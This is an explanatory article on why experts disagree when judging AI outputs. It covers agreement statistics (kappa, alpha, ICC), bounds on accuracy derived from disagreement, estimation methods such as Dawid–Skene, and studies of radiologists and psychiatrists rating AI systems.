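# Disagreement among experts as a sign that AI outputs can no longer be reliably judged

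## Ground truth, expert labels and how agreement is measured

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually means comparing what it produced with what people think it should have produced. For example, doctors write the answer key for a test of medical knowledge, and reviewers mark each of a chatbot's replies as acceptable or not. The reviewers are often experts, because many of the tasks are now so hard that nobody else could tell a good answer from a bad one.

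Two specialists who read the same output often reach different verdicts. Some researchers worry that if the best available judges cannot agree, there may be no reliable verdict to score the system against, and human evaluation (people judging whether an AI output is correct, good or safe) may have reached its limit. Whether this follows depends on why the experts disagree and on what the usual figures for agreement measure.

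### Where reference answers come from

*Ground truth* is the correct answer or verdict, if one exists, against which evaluators score an output. A *reference answer* is the answer that a test's makers recorded as correct. People in the field often use the two terms interchangeably, but a reference answer can be wrong.

Some reference answers come from proof or calculation, so 384 plus 776 is 1,160 regardless of anyone's opinion. Others come from experiment, as when an evaluator runs a program that the AI system wrote to see whether it sorts the list. A forecast of next month's inflation gets its reference answer later, when the statistics office publishes the figure. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) divide such standards into those set by a theory, such as the rules of arithmetic, and those observed in the world, such as how far a golf ball stops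 from its target. They point out that many professions have neither, so only expert opinion is left for judging work such as a film review, an instructor's grade or a magistrate's sentence.

Expert opinion is also the only one of these sources that needs agreement to work. Two instructors who disagree about an essay can't settle the matter by checking an independent answer, as they could with a sum. Test makers therefore take the majority label, the one most raters chose, or use adjudication, in which the raters discuss the case or a further expert decides. Agreement then produces the answer and is also the main evidence that the answer is good. The practice is widespread. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons on which the human experts agree about 80% of the time.

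The line between opinion and the other sources of ground truth is not sharp. Experiments could settle many questions, but asking an expert costs less, so the expert's opinion goes into the answer key instead. When experts disagree on such a question, at least one of them is wrong, whereas disagreement about a film may only reflect different tastes.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is whether repeated or independent judgements give the same result, and *validity* is whether a judgement measures what it is supposed to measure. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat agreement between a rater and a gold standard as validity and agreement between raters as reliability.

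Agreement among reviewers can rise while the quality of their judgments falls. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026, describes a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right. Another fails it because a citizen who followed the advice would miss the deadline. Under a narrower rubric that asked only whether the stated facts were accurate, the two reviewers would agree perfectly, but both would pass a harmful answer. Tallam adds that five people who share a misunderstanding will agree very consistently and still be wrong.

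Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, make a similar complaint about AI in education, where developers treat agreement between human graders as the main test of whether labelled data are good enough to use. They argue that high agreement can hide shallow labelling, and they want labels checked against something other than more labels. In one of their cases, people learning to tutor answered open questions and multiple-choice questions on the same skill. The multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.421 with human grades for the open answers, at 0.406 with grades from the language model GPT-4o, and at 0.477 with grades from another model, LearnLM. These correlations are modest, and a multiple-choice test is a rough measure of the ability to tutor. But the comparison tests human and machine graders in the same way, without assuming that the human grades are correct.

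Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long AI-written texts. More than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with one another, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

### Why experts disagree

When several experts independently label the same outputs and disagree, one explanation is that a correct answer exists but is hard to find. Forecasting provides the clearest examples because the correct answer eventually becomes known. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, compared a large set of expert forecasts with the true values. The forecasts varied widely, and many experts were far from the right answer. Extreme errors were so frequent that the average forecast might never stabilize, however many experts were added.

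Experts may also disagree because the question is underspecified and they interpret it differently. *NewsBench* (2026), a study of the quality of AI news reporting, had experts check claims for accuracy and found an agreement of only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts' recorded reasoning showed that most of the divergence came from how strictly each expert applied the standard, not from different views of the facts. For example, if an AI system wrote "half" where its source had "nearly half", two experts who know exactly what the source contains can still label the claim differently until someone specifies how exact a claim must be.

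Finally, experts may weigh values or aims differently, and then there is no single correct answer. Tallam's example is a customer-service bot that can either offer a refund immediately or push for troubleshooting. Reviewers could know everything about the product and the customer and still disagree, because one cares more about the customer's time and another about the company's costs. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that psychiatrists who rate chatbot replies divide over clinical philosophy in much the same way. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) likewise warns that disagreement between its two expert annotators need not be noise, since experts can legitimately have different priorities. The study then had a third person, a medical doctor, turn the disagreements into consensus labels. That seems reasonable for factual errors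 but harder to defend for differences in priorities.

Only a difference of values or aims means that ground truth does not exist. A hard question has a ground truth, though the experts may be unable to find it. In both cases there is no trustworthy answer to score an AI system against now, but the distinction affects what to do next. Time, an experiment or a better-informed expert may resolve a hard question, and a clearer instruction will fix an underspecified one. None of these will settle a difference of values or aims, such as the one over the refund. Tallam thinks the institution should make that choice itself rather than leave it to a majority vote among hired annotators.

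Fuller instructions can give a question of values a correct answer. If the instructions include the company's refund policy, experts can correctly answer "which reply is best under this policy?", and much practical rubric-writing consists of adding such details. But differences of value are more than underspecification, because someone chose the policy rather than discovering it. Another company could choose differently without making a mistake, so the test now measures conformity with a choice.

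Any of these causes, or a mixture of them, could produce an agreement of 0.39, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the experts' stated reasons.

### Cohen's kappa and the effect of lopsided labels

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of items to which two people independently gave the same label. Its weakness is that people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

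κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains the numerator as the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, and the denominator as what perfect raters would have achieved. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. With two labels, Pe is the product of the two raters' rates of "positive" plus the product of their rates of "negative".

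Suppose two raters label 100 items and agree on 90 of them. If each uses each of the two labels half the time, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8. If each rater instead marks 95 of the 100 items positive and they still agree on 90, Pe is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly more than the observed agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

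| Both positive | Raters split | Both negative | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The two lower rows are among the cases that Shankar and Bangdiwala work through. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti had described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox, but the cells in the bottom row make it less paradoxical. Each rater marked five items negative, and they never picked the same item. If "negative" means "unsafe", their 90% agreement consists entirely of outputs that both raters let through, and they have shown no shared ability to recognise an unsafe output.

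*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes the fair objection that raters may mark nearly everything positive because nearly everything is positive, and that kappa cannot give them credit for recognising this. But a sample with almost no negative items also cannot show whether the raters are good at spotting them, so a kappa near zero in such a sample is weak evidence of anything, including incompetence.

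In real evaluations, experts can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. On the 908 points that two scientists judged, they agreed 85.8% of the time about whether the point was correct, with a kappa of 0.28, and 88.0% of the time about whether it had enough evidence behind it, with a kappa of 0.12. Agreement on correctness was 84.7% for points from human reviewers, with a kappa of 0.12, and 87.6% for points from AI reviewers, with a kappa of 0.47. Because the raw figures are only about three percentage points apart, and a good part of the gap between the kappas comes from how often the scientists used each label, these results don't show that scientists agree four times as well about AI reviews.

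Raw agreement can also rise because the labels have become more lopsided. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether AI agents had complied with a written policy. Their raw agreement rose from 0.650 in the first round to 0.742 later, but kappa stayed at 0.306. Both annotators had started to answer "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement to about 0.63 (calculated from the kappa formula).

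Oddly, kappa can also be higher for two experts who differ in strictness than for two who are equally strict, even when raw agreement is the same. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's cases with 60% raw agreement, two raters who each mark 60% of the items positive get a kappa of 0.17, while two who mark 30% and 60% positive get 0.26.

Statisticians have proposed several replacements. The simplest is 2Po − 1, which gives 0.80 in every row of the table. Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement in a different way and gives 0.89 in the bottom row. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised and which gives 0.895 in that row. These measures treat chance slightly differently, and none gives the single correct figure. The choice between them can change the reported conclusion. In the study of AI reviewers, the scientists' agreement on correctness was "fair" by kappa but "almost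 perfect" by AC1 (0.82), according to a customary verbal scale. Readers also need the raw agreement and the label frequencies to interpret such a result.

### What Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation add

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and, in its basic form, for categories without an order. Expert panels are often larger, their members skip items, and they score on scales. Krippendorff's alpha handles all of this by starting from disagreement:

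α = 1 − Do / De

In Krippendorff's alpha, Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if the raters had drawn their values at random from the pooled data. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), this lets alpha handle any number of raters and categories, any type of scale, missing data and small samples. The ability to handle any type of scale probably matters most for AI evaluation. On a five-point quality scale, alpha can count a 4 against a 5 as a small disagreement and a 1 against a 5 as a large one, whereas basic kappa counts both as equal disagreements.

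Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. The alpha of 0.39 in *NewsBench* is well below both thresholds. Using alpha does not solve the problem of lopsided labels, since it also comes to about −0.05 for the bottom row of the table.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items being rated rather than from the raters. For example, if real differences between outputs contribute a variance of 1.0 and the raters' differences and inconsistencies contribute 0.25, the ICC is 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.8. *Validating Automated Sentiment Analysis of Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Patient Texts* gives the usual bands: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above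 0.9 is excellent.

The ICC comes in several versions, and readers need to know which one the researchers used. If one rater always scores exactly one point below another, a version that measures consistency ignores the gap, while one that measures absolute agreement penalises it. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality (SIDP-IV)*, a study of psychiatric interviews with adolescents, used a consistency version. *When Experts Disagree* (2018), on expert surveys in political science, notes that some writers reserve "reliability" for consistency and "agreement" for whether one rater could replace another. If an AI system needs 3 points out of 5 to pass, a constant one-point gap between raters can decide whether it passes, and a consistency ICC will not reveal that gap.

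A narrow range of quality lowers the ICC, much as lopsided labels lower kappa. If the same raters, with the same variance of 0.25, score outputs so similar in quality that real differences also contribute only 0.25, the ICC drops from 0.8 to 0.5. This drop happens because the outputs differ less, even though the raters are no worse at their job.

### Must experts agree in order to be experts?

Psychologists were debating the meaning of disagreement long before there were chatbots to rate. In 1974 Hillel Einhorn argued that consensus is a necessary condition of expertise. If two people give contradictory answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, and it is hard to credit that person with expertise on the point. Einhorn nevertheless reported sizable disagreement among experts, which on this view casts doubt on their expertise.

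James Shanteau replied in a 2001 chapter, *What Does It Mean When Experts Disagree?*, that disagreement is normal in fields whose expertise nobody seriously doubts. He quotes an older remark that "the history of scholarship is a record of disagreements". The amount of disagreement varies by field. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. Few people would infer that sports forecasters know their subject better than doctors do. These numbers do not refute Einhorn's claim that agreement is necessary for expertise, because that claim does not imply that experts who agree more are more competent. But they do suggest that agreement depends on the task at least as much as on the experts' competence.

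The dispute depends on whether the question has one correct answer. If it does, and the question is clear, Einhorn's logic is sound for that question. When experts weigh aims differently, two of them can contradict each other without either being wrong. Hard questions fall in between because expertise comes in degrees. Two forecasters may both do far better than a layperson and still give different numbers. Shanteau did not think disagreement was harmless, either. Shanteau's earlier list of conditions under which experts perform well includes agreement among the experts about the material in front of them, along with predictable problems and available feedback.

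Shanteau and David Weiss also proposed a way to assess experts that requires neither agreement among them nor known correct answers. Each judge sees the same cases more than once. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS, divides discrimination (how much a judge's answers differ between cases) by inconsistency (how much they differ when a case is repeated). A good judge should score high, but so would one who consistently applied a wrong rule, and Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high score does not guarantee correct work.

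Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on tasks with indisputable answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target. Ranking people by CWS correlated moderately with ranking them by accuracy (0.46 for the arithmetic and 0.68 for the putting). Ranking them by closeness to the group's average answer matched accuracy closely in both tasks. So consensus, the standard that Einhorn favoured, was a good substitute for the truth here, though the participants could all do these tasks reasonably well. Consensus is less reliable on questions at the edge of what experts know. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

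## What agreement rates can and cannot prove about accuracy

If each question has one correct answer, Einhorn's point about contradictory experts can be quantified, because the rate at which experts disagree limits how accurate they can be as a group. This limit can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, because experts can make the same mistakes. Estimating accuracy from an agreement rate therefore requires an assumption about how often they do, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

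### The cap that disagreement sets

Suppose two doctors label the same 100 scans and give different labels to 20 of them. On each of those 20 scans at least one doctor is wrong, so they have made at least 20 errors between them. If d is the share of items on which they disagree, and e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, then:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

With 20% disagreement, the doctors' average accuracy is at most 90%. One of them could be right about all 100 scans, but the other would then be right about at most 80. This limit holds for any number of labels and any level of skill, whether or not the doctors influenced each other.

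A larger panel can give a tighter cap on average accuracy. If five doctors split three to two on a scan, at most three are right, so their average accuracy on such scans cannot exceed 60%.

The 80 scans on which the two doctors agree prove much less, because the doctors may be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one doctor is right about each disputed scan, and their average accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), write the relationship for two labels as:

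A = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Here A is the agreement rate and e₁₂ is the share of items that both raters get wrong. Agreement rises when the raters make fewer errors, but also when more of their errors fall on the same items. Two raters who are each wrong 30% of the time could agree on anywhere from 40% to 100% of the items.

### An alarm that needs no answer key

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* uses this asymmetry to build an alarm for AI judges, which are language models used to grade other models' outputs. The user chooses a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every label. A program then searches all possible answer keys for one under which every judge could have met the standard. If no such key exists, at least one judge has fallen short, and the alarm goes off.

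The paper's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. For each pair of chatbot answers, a grader chooses "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". The people who made the dataset, voting as a panel, chose A 5 times, B 10 times and tie 10 times. The language model GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and tie 3 times. Suppose that, for each label in the answer key, each grader must get more than two-thirds of the items right. GPT-4 chose tie only 3 times, so the key can contain at most 4 ties, because 3 right out of 5 would be only 60%. Similarly, the key can contain at most 5 As, because GPT-4 chose A only 4 times, and at most 14 Bs, because the panel chose B only 10 times. These limits add up to 23 items, but the test had 25, so no answer key would let both graders meet the standard.

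The paper reports a lower trigger point, at which any standard above 46% would set off the alarm, but its own counts don't support this. If the answer key had 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both graders could be at least two-thirds right on every label. The method is sound, but these two graders are easier to reconcile than the paper suggests.

The alarm doesn't identify which judge failed. This simple form uses only each judge's totals, so it also misses judges who disagree on every item but have the same total for each label. An appendix gives the equations for a stricter version that compares the judges item by item. No version can detect judges who agree on a wrong answer. And if the questions have no correct answers, the alarm may go off even though no judge is at fault.

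The paper also proposes a reporting standard for researchers who publish an answer key made by disagreeing experts. They would have to state the highest average accuracy the experts could have had, given their disagreements. This would be an improvement, because "the experts agreed 80% of the time" sounds more reassuring than "the experts were on average at most 90% accurate". But readers could easily mistake the new figure, which is a maximum, for an estimate of the experts' actual accuracy.

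### Estimating accuracy when errors are independent

The simplest assumption that yields an estimate is that errors are independent, meaning that when one rater gets an item wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Take two labels and two raters who share the same accuracy p. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

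A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Agreement | Highest possible average accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When agreement is high, the estimate is almost the same as the cap, because accurate raters with independent errors rarely err together. When agreement is low, small changes in agreement shift the estimate a lot. An agreement rate of 0.50 implies that the raters are guessing, while 0.52 implies an accuracy of 0.60. On a 100-item test, chance alone typically moves the agreement rate by about five points, so a test of that size could not distinguish these two cases.

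The equation has a second solution, 1 − p. Two raters who are each 11% accurate agree exactly as often as two who are each 89% accurate, since reversing every answer leaves the agreement unchanged. Choosing between the solutions requires assuming that the raters do better than chance. That is usually reasonable for experts, though perhaps not on a question that rests on a misconception common in their field.

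Two raters are also not enough if their skills may differ. An agreement of 0.80 fits two raters who are each 89% accurate, but it also fits a perfect rater paired with one who is 80% accurate. A third rater solves this problem. Write s = 2p − 1 for each rater, so that s is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If errors are independent, then for any pair of raters:

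2A₁₂ − 1 = s₁ × s₂

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 0.80 of the items, raters 1 and 3 on 0.74, and raters 2 and 3 on 0.68. The left-hand sides are then 0.60, 0.48 and 0.36. Multiplying the two equations that contain s₁ and dividing by the one that doesn't gives s₁² = 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.80, so s₁ is 0.894. Then s₂ = 0.60 / 0.894 = 0.671 and s₃ = 0.48 / 0.894 = 0.537. The accuracies are therefore about 0.95, 0.84 and 0.77, although the mirror solution, with accuracies of 0.05, 0.16 and 0.23, still fits the same agreement rates. Surprisingly, this calculation ranks the three raters and estimates their accuracies without using any correct answers. Platanios and colleagues give an equivalent solution in terms of error rates.

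The general method is older and comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* shows how to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method allows more than two labels and gives each rater a separate table of error rates, so it can represent a doctor who often calls a moderate case severe but rarely the reverse. It starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority label, and estimates each rater's error rates from that guess. It then makes a new guess that gives better raters more weight, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, counts this model among the most influential for labels collected from many people. The review also states the model's key assumption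 that raters' answers are independent of one another once the true label is fixed.

### Why errors coincide even when raters work alone

Raters who never speak to each other can still make errors on the same items. For example, two safety reviewers might both pass every harmless output and each independently catch 60% of the harmful ones. If half of the outputs are harmful, each reviewer is 80% accurate. They agree on all the harmless outputs and 52% of the harmful ones, or 76% overall. From that agreement rate, the two-rater formula gives an accuracy of 86%, which is too high because all their errors fall on the harmful half.

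In this example the errors are independent once the true label is fixed, so the Dawid–Skene assumption holds even though the simpler assumption fails. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, argues that the three-rater solution of Platanios and colleagues is incorrect because it rests on "an impossible factorization of terms". The replacement gives each rater a separate accuracy for each label. With three raters and two labels, the seven unknowns are two accuracies per rater and the share of items that truly have the first label. The eight possible voting patterns supply seven independent frequencies, just enough to narrow the answer to two candidates.

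Using a separate accuracy for each label doesn't help if some harmful outputs are blatant and others subtle, because the reviewers' errors will be concentrated in the subtle ones. *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) proves that when items vary in difficulty, the square-root formula above gives the highest average accuracy consistent with the agreement, and the true accuracy is lower. The proof covers pairs of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) that the same learning method produces from different training data. In the paper's experiments with randomly chosen training data, an error estimate based on disagreement was too low on every dataset, even though the researchers used the training error instead whenever it was larger.

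Neural networks show the same effect. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) describes training a network twice on the same data with different random starting points. Two such networks could disagree on anywhere from none of the items to twice their error rate, but in practice they disagreed about as often as each one erred. By the algebra above, at least half of each network's errors must fall on items the other also gets wrong. If their errors were independent and their error rate low, the networks would disagree almost twice as often as they do.

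Platanios and colleagues tested their estimates on a system whose classifiers sort noun phrases into 15 categories, such as rivers and beverages, with about 20,000 labelled examples in each. They used the labels only to check the results. When they assumed that three of the classifiers made independent errors, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is a lot, since many of the true error rates were below 10%, and some of the estimates were impossible values. The system's designers had worked hard to make the errors independent, but the rate at which two classifiers erred together still differed from the rate expected under independence. On average, the difference was about eight times the expected rate.

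Without the independence assumption, there are too many unknowns. Three raters have seven error rates (three individual, three for pairs and one for all three) but only four agreement rates, and error rates still outnumber agreement rates however many raters are added. Because infinitely many solutions fit the data, Platanios and colleagues chose the one in which the errors were as close to independent as possible. With four classifiers, this cut the average miss to 0.5 points on the noun phrases. On a second dataset, where classifiers used brain scans to tell which of two story passages someone was reading, the average miss was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. The approach can work well, but the agreement rates alone don't show whether it has.

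A method that assumes independence sometimes returns an estimate that cannot be an accuracy, which is a warning that the assumption has failed. After discarding the groups of three classifiers that produced such estimates, Corrada-Emmanuel found that some of the remaining groups gave estimates within about 1% of the truth, although even small correlations remained hard to handle. Scoring each rater against the majority vote gives no such warning, because it always produces a plausible number, even when that number is badly wrong.

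### What a shared error does to the estimate

The most damaging case is an error that everyone makes. Suppose two raters give the same wrong answer on a share q of the items, perhaps because they learned the same outdated rule, and on the rest they are right with probability p, independently of each other. Then:

true accuracy = (1 − q) × p

agreement = q + (1 − q) × (p² + (1 − p)²)

The table shows what happens when p is 0.95 and the shared error spreads.

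| Share of items with the shared error | Agreement | Accuracy inferred from agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

As raters share more errors, their accuracy falls but they agree more, so the formula infers a higher accuracy. With a shared error on 30% of the items, the inferred accuracy is 0.97 and the true accuracy is 0.67. Adding a third rater who makes the same error would not reveal the problem, because all three pairs would agree on 93% of the items and the three-rater equations would return 0.97 for each rater. Kappa and similar measures don't help, since they correct only for chance agreement.

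Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They show that a panel's yes/no answers reveal nothing about the true share of positive items if the raters' errors may depend on one another in any way. Suppose that a panel marks 30% of outputs as harmful. Its members might respond in exactly the same way to harmful and harmless outputs, and no pattern of votes can rule this out, so the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%. It isn't enough to assume that harmful outputs attract at least as many "harmful" votes as harmless ones do, because the numbers could still be equal. The paper is about panels of language models, but the proof applies to any kind of rater.

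Chen and colleagues also show how to recover some information by testing the raters on items whose true labels are known from a source outside the panel. Suppose the test shows that the panel catches at least 90% of harmful outputs and clears at least 95% of harmless ones. If the panel marks 30% of new outputs as harmful, the true share is at most 0.30 / 0.90, or 33%, because the panel may have missed a tenth of the harmful outputs. It is at least (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 26%, because some of the marks may be false alarms. This range is useful if the test items resemble the new ones.

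Studies have found that AI judges' errors can be very far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate that ten AI judges supplied about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items.

### Scoring a new expert against the majority

Most evaluators take the majority label as correct and count how often an AI system, or another expert, matches it. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that a new expert's expected score equals the agreement rate, which here means the share of votes that the majority label received. If 60% of experts choose the majority label for an item, another expert from the same group has about a 60% chance of choosing it. An expert's chance of scoring 80 or more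 on a 100-item test is about 1 in 60,000 if that share is 60%, and 99% if it is 90%.

In a test on 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists had independently labelled each image for findings such as an enlarged heart, and three others had read the same images. When all five labellers agreed, the other three matched their label 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the other three matched the majority label 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

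A score of 63% on disputed X-rays measures how often radiologists match the panel's majority, not how often they are right, since the majority may be wrong. The drop from 95% suggests that the disputed X-rays are harder, or that the question is less clear for them. Suppose instead that every radiologist were 95% accurate on every X-ray, with independent errors and with "yes" and "no" equally common. In a three-to-two vote, two votes on each side would cancel out, leaving one vote that is right 95% of the time. Another radiologist would match that vote about 90% of the time.

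The same data show why weak and strong raters look alike where agreement is low. The accuracies below are for "support devices", the label for medical equipment visible in the image.

| Votes for the majority label | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Radiologists beat both AI models by 26 points on X-rays where the expert vote was unanimous, but by only 5 to 7 points on disputed ones. Random guessing scores about 50% on any yes/no question. Where the vote is three to two, an expert's expected score is about 60%, which is only about 10 points better than guessing, compared with about 50 points better where the vote is unanimous. With only 50 disputed X-rays, luck can easily move a score by seven points, enough to hide or even reverse the remaining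 difference. Elangovan and colleagues found that the older model Gemini 2.5 scored higher than Gemini 3 on disputed X-rays but lower on unanimous ones.

A bigger test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't widen the gap. The same paper analysed a language test in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Four AI models scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on 1,599 items where three of the five labellers agreed, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on 5,759 items where all five agreed.

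Low agreement among experts does not cap an AI system's score. Suppose that 60% of radiologists would say "yes" to each of a set of X-rays. A panel of five will then return a "yes" majority about 68% of the time. A system that has learned to predict the panel can always answer "yes" and match the majority 68% of the time, while a radiologist who votes the way colleagues do will match it about 54% of the time. The radiologist's score would approach 60% only with a very large panel. The system would appear to beat the experts without being any better at reading X-rays.

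Elangovan and colleagues recommend collecting several expert labels per item when the experts' own scores are low, and reporting results separately for each level of agreement. That seems sensible, and it would have exposed the 26-point gap that an average over all the X-rays partly hides. But it means that comparisons rest mainly on the items that experts find easy. They treat the older Gemini model's lead on disputed X-rays as misleading, which assumes, probably often correctly, that the ranking on unanimous X-rays carries over to the hard ones. But if a system were better than radiologists at reading the disputed X-rays, comparing its answers with the majority label could not show this. Researchers would need evidence from outside the panel, such as a later scan or a biopsy.

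## Expert panels that rate AI outputs

When radiologists disagree about an X-ray, a biopsy may later show who was right. Most of what a chatbot writes has no such test, so developers ask panels of experts to rate it. Reported agreement on these panels ranges from close to chance to 94%, depending heavily on what the researchers asked and how they measured agreement.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

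In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) to 90 invented messages in the voice of people with mental health problems. Each message tested for one of ten risks, such as a reply that supports suicidal thoughts, goes along with a delusion or punishes behaviour typical of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the writer described them. For example, the writer of one message about drinking mentions only an after-work routine that has become more "elaborate", but in the blunt version admits to drinking far more than ever.

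The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other replies. Each then scored every reply alone, without knowing which model had written it. They rated eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a rubric that described each score in words.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
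| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

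Differences between the replies account for less than a third of the variance in the ratings, even on active listening, the factor with the best agreement. The researchers consider any ICC below 0.40 poor.

An alpha of −0.203 means the psychiatrists agreed less than would be expected by chance. This can happen when raters rank replies in opposite orders, but also when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, they would always be two points apart, while two ratings drawn at random from the pool would differ only about half the time. Alpha would be close to −1, even though they never disagreed about which reply was better. The ICC for boundaries is just above zero, so the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together slightly across replies.

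The researchers also measured how far the three scores for each reply lay from their average. The typical distance was 0.598 points for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest of the ten risks. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although the distance for hallucinations is marginally higher in its table, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real (its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256 points), but it is small compared with the gaps between the psychiatrists.

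### Clinical philosophies and a loose rubric

Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. Carelessness would not explain such a consistent difference, because careless raters would err in both directions. The gap was largest on boundaries, which covers whether a reply makes the chatbot's limits clear and recommends professional help when needed. A's average there was 1.69 points above C's, on a scale that spans four points. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

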